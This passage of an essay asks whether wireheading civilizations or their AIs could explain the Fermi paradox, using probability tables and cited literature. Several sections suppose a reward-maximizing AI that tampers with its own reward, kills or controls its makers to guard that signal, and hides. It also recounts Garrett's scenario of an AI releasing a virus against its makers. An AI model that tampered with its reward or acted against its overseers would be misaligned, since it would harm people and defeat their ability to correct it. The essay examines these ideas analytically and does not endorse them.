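Smart argues by analogy with biological development that every civilization will do this. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), he compares civilizations that stay in ordinary space to developmental failures, which are very rare late in an organism's life cycle. He accepts that young civilizations might broadcast briefly or do some engineering in small parts of a few galaxies. But even very rare failures may be too common to explain the silence, since one such civilization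 could fill a galaxy. Ivliev also points out that turning inward doesn't rule out expansion. A civilization could do nearly all of its computing at home and still use a small share of its resources to send a few probes to nearby stars as a backup.

### When the AI wireheads and its makers do not

Lem, Stent and Miller all describe civilizations whose members give themselves up to artificial reward. The Lebowski theorem suggests a different version, in which the civilization's AI wireheads instead of the members, and so never expands. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) briefly describes such a case. An AI that acts as a world government suddenly finds a way to set its own reward to the maximum, and halts. The machines it controls, including home robots, transport and medical implants, would probably halt or malfunction too.

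People sometimes confuse this with a third story, in which an AI wireheads its makers. In Herbert Franke's novel *The Orchid Cage* (1963), machines built to maximize human happiness reduce people to disembodied pleasure centres. That would explain why the people stay at home, but not why the machines do, since they are still working and could travel.

For the AI version to explain the silence, all of the following have to be true of every civilization that could otherwise have expanded:

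1. It relies on AI to expand.
2. That AI is a reward maximizer and can tamper with its reward.
3. It tampers before anybody has launched probes that can spread without it.
4. It then stays where it is, and does nothing that astronomers could see from far away.
5. Its makers never replace it with an AI that works, and never expand without one.

The third condition is hard to meet because an AI that can steer and repair a probe may be much less intelligent than one that can defeat its engineers' precautions. A civilization could therefore send out less intelligent probes first and build the AI that wireheads later. The probes might wirehead too, and nobody could reach them to undo it. But if the probes build copies of themselves, those that wirehead stop copying while the others continue, so after a few generations most probes would be ones that don't wirehead.

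The fifth condition, which concerns the makers, may be the hardest to satisfy. If they are alive and free, they will switch off the useless AI and try a different design, as developers on Earth would. Suppose that 99 per cent of a civilization's AIs wirehead, and that it needs a century to recover each time. The chance that the first 100 all wirehead is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so most such civilizations would have a working AI within 10,000 years.

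The explanation therefore needs something to stop the makers from trying again. They could have become so dependent on the AI that they die when it halts, although it would be surprising if this killed everyone on every planet. The AI could also kill or control them, because a reward maximizer has a motive to protect its reward signal from anyone who might interrupt it. But then the AI isn't idle, and the explanation requires it to be active enough to defeat a civilization yet never spread beyond its home planet.

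### How nearly universal wireheading would have to be

Both versions have to apply to every civilization. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), the background paper for a search for alien waste heat, quotes Michael Hart's objection to all explanations based on how aliens typically behave. Such an explanation might account for why the inhabitants of one planet didn't visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but to explain why nobody has ever come, it must hold for every species, whatever its biology or politics, at every stage of its history after it learns to travel in space. The paper calls the failure to notice this the "monocultural fallacy".

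If each of N civilizations independently wireheads with probability p, and any that doesn't will expand, the chance that none expands is pᴺ. When N is large, this chance is small unless p is very close to 1.

| Number of civilizations | Chance that none expands if 99.9% wirehead | Share that must wirehead for an even chance of silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.3% |
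| 1,000 | 37% | 99.93% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 99.993% |

If each of 10,000 civilizations has a 99.9 per cent chance of wireheading, about ten would expand on average, and the chance that none do is about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance of silence, each civilization's chance of avoiding wireheading must be less than 1 in 14,000.

Hart's point about time makes this explanation even harder to defend. If a wireheaded civilization had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving up wireheading and expanding in any million years, only 37 per cent of such civilizations would still be wireheading after a billion years.

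If there have been only a few civilizations, wireheading doesn't have to be as close to certain. With ten, a 93 per cent chance for each is enough. But in that case, whatever made civilizations so scarce explains most of the silence, and wireheading only has to account for the few that remain.

The calculation also changes if the civilizations aren't independent. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) favors explanations that need only a few independent causes. One of its examples is a gamma-ray burst, which could cause mass extinctions across a large part of the Galaxy at once. Wireheading would happen separately on each planet, so it could have a common cause only if some law made it unavoidable. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that such a law exists, and that otherwise each civilization independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of wireheading. The chance that all 10,000 civilizations are silent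 then rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 10, almost entirely because the law might exist.

A tendency that all civilizations share would not have this effect. If intelligent beings are only strongly tempted, and 99.9 per cent give in, the figure is again 1 in 22,000. The formal work on reward maximizers doesn't establish a law without exceptions either, because alien engineers could presumably also think of agents with utility functions.

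### Selection for those who resist

Turchin and Denkenberger consider whether widespread wireheading could explain the Fermi paradox, but argue that natural selection would probably prevent it. Some people would succumb, but others would be especially reluctant. Most people know about opiates and could get them, but have no interest in starting. Minds that rely more on rules than on rewards would have an advantage, and in the long run selection would favour them despite any new form of stimulation. Miller makes a similar point about his own theory. He expects the future to belong to families with self-control and a horror of virtual entertainment, and thinks that similar aliens may have prevailed on a few other planets.

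This could happen quickly. Suppose one family in 1,000 resists artificial reward, passes the resistance on to its children, and raises twice as many children as other families. The ratio of resisters to everyone else then doubles each generation, and resisters become the majority after ten generations, or about 300 years.

But Turchin and Denkenberger doubt whether adaptation would come in time. Societies have coped with earlier addictions because these spread slowly enough for people to develop customs and laws, or affected only a small part of the population. New methods could arrive much faster and depend on little more than knowledge, which is hard to ban. Easy access would add to the risk, because nearly everyone would sometimes feel the urge to press a button that brought a burst of reward. The resisters in the example above might not stay resistant, since each generation would face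 better technology than the one before.

A delay makes little difference to the Fermi paradox, however. A civilization that wasted 10,000 years before its resisters took over would still have had almost the whole age of the Galaxy to expand. To explain the silence, wireheading has to destroy a population before the population can adapt. Turchin and Denkenberger think wireheading alone is unlikely to cause human extinction, because it is hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at the same time. They think it could contribute to a collapse, which might later end in extinction. The habit might continue after a collapse if, for instance, plants engineered to produce drugs were still growing. Any method that needed factories would be gone, and the survivors could start to recover.

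The objection is weaker against the AI version, because selection needs a population that varies, and a single AI that governs a planet has no competitors. Rees and Livio argue similarly in Scientific American that machine successors won't have evolved by natural selection, so they need not be aggressive or expansionist and might live quietly for a billion years. This is a fair reply to the assumption that all intelligent beings want to spread, but it only shows that some machines might not. Ivliev thinks rational machines would still have different values, and one that cared about preserving life or knowledge would have a reason to send out probes.

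### Whether a wireheading AI would be visible

An AI guarding its reward might be detectable. If Bostrom is right that it would keep gathering resources to make its signal safer, it could end up using much of its star's energy, or that of many stars. Whatever it did with this energy, it would give off waste heat, which telescopes can see as infrared light. According to Ivliev, the survey that followed the 2014 background paper looked for galaxies whose starlight had largely been turned into such heat, and found no obvious cases. So wireheads that take over whole galaxies are rare or don't exist, but the survey is much weaker evidence against wireheads that use a single star.

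A defender of the wireheading explanation can reply that a small, hidden installation might be safer. Storing a number at its maximum takes little energy, whereas a structure around a star is visible from far away and could attract a rival. An AI that knew nothing about its neighbours might reasonably choose to stay hidden.

To stay hidden, a civilization would have to conceal every artefact it makes from every possible means of surveillance, as a reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) pointed out. A single installation is also vulnerable, because one collision or fault could end the reward permanently. A patient AI might therefore prefer to keep a few hidden copies around other stars. It would then be expanding, though perhaps too discreetly for us to notice.

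How far a wireheading AI spreads would depend on its patience. A probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light takes 10,000 years to reach a star 100 light-years away. An AI with a discount factor of 0.999 per year gives a reward that far in the future a weight of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, again about 1 in 22,000, so it would have practically no reason to send the probe. The discount factor would have to be about 0.99993 per year for the reward to count half as much as one today. A wirehead that is patient by ordinary standards could therefore fortify its own planet and ignore other stars, which is probably the best defence of the AI version. This explanation still requires every such AI to be patient enough to hide from visitors but too impatient to protect itself against the death of its star.

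### Garrett's alternative

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes that AI could silence a civilization more simply, by destroying it. He suggests that AI develops much faster than space travel. Rival groups might use it as a weapon and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligent AI might find its makers a nuisance and release a deadly virus. A species living on several planets could survive such a disaster on one of them, but Garrett expects the disaster to come before a species can spread that far. He estimates that a civilization sends out detectable radio signals for only 100 to 200 years.

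He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions to estimate how many civilizations are broadcasting at any one time. Astronomers know the first few terms fairly well, and these multiply to about 0.1 per year. The remaining terms, for how often life, intelligence and technology arise, multiply to another 0.1 on an optimistic view. The number of civilizations broadcasting is then 0.01 × L, or one to two in the whole Galaxy, so it isn't surprising that radio searches have found nothing.

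This explains why nobody is broadcasting now, but not why nobody expanded earlier. On the same optimistic figures, a new civilization arises every 100 years, or ten million in a billion years. Even if only about one in 14 million escaped, there would be just an even chance that none of them ever expanded. Garrett mentions that biologists put the uncertain terms many orders of magnitude lower. If they are lower by a factor of a million, only about ten civilizations have arisen in a billion years, which would explain most of the silence without Garrett's disaster or wireheading.

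Garrett's explanation and the wireheading explanation require opposite behavior from the AI. Garrett's AI can be as capable and ambitious as necessary until its makers are dead, but after that it should spread through the Galaxy. He says a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel. Centauri Dreams objects that astronomers should then be able to see the machines' activity. Garrett takes the lack of any such signs to mean that machine civilizations are very rare too. A nuclear war could destroy the AI along with its makers, but an AI that released a virus would presumably survive.

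The two proposals could be combined if an AI killed its makers because they threatened its reward signal, and then stayed quiet with the signal at its maximum. This would explain the silence of the surviving machines, which are a problem for Garrett's proposal, and remove the surviving makers, who are a problem for the wireheading proposal. But both events would have to happen in almost every civilization, so the combination is less probable than either event alone.

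### Whether the silence is evidence for wireheading

We would expect silence if all civilizations wireheaded, so the silence raises the probability of that hypothesis. It also raises the probability of every other hypothesis that predicts silence. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with the probabilities in the first column of figures below.

| Hypothesis | Before considering the silence | Chance of silence if it is true | After |
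| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilizations are common and all wirehead | 5% | 100% | 8% |
| Civilizations are common and stay quiet or die out for other reasons | 15% | 100% | 25% |
| Civilizations are common and at least one has expanded visibly | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| No other civilization has arisen near enough to reach us | 40% | 100% | 67% |

The silence rules out the third hypothesis, so the others gain its 40 per cent in proportion to their prior probabilities. Wireheading rises from 5 to 8 per cent but remains one-eighth as probable as our being alone, so anyone who thinks it is the best explanation must have had some other reason to favour it from the start.

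The second row has many competing explanations. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that fast-growing civilizations don't last, while slower ones may exist unseen. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) proposes that very advanced AIs would gain less and less from further growth, and so might not multiply much even with plentiful resources. Ivliev expects that civilizations able to expand would do so with small, quiet probes, though he thinks none has arisen close enough to reach us. Some of these explanations, like wireheading, have trouble accounting for every civilization. But several require only ordinary caution or scarcity, not a disputed theory about what reward-trained machines would pursue.

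The possibility that we are alone is a stronger alternative to wireheading than it may seem. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, argues that once we properly account for how little we know, it was never unlikely that we would be alone in the Galaxy, or even in the observable universe. For example, someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of 100 other civilizations and a 90 per cent chance of none expects ten on average, even though the most likely outcome by far is that there are none. If our position is roughly like this, the silence is not surprising and we don't need wireheading to explain it.

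Even if aliens do wirehead, their silence is little evidence about whether self-improvement stalls. An AI that tampered with its reward at about the human level and never improved further would be silent, but so would one that went through a complete intelligence explosion, took control of its reward and then hid. The sceptic needs the first case to be the usual one, and we couldn't tell the two apart from many light-years away.
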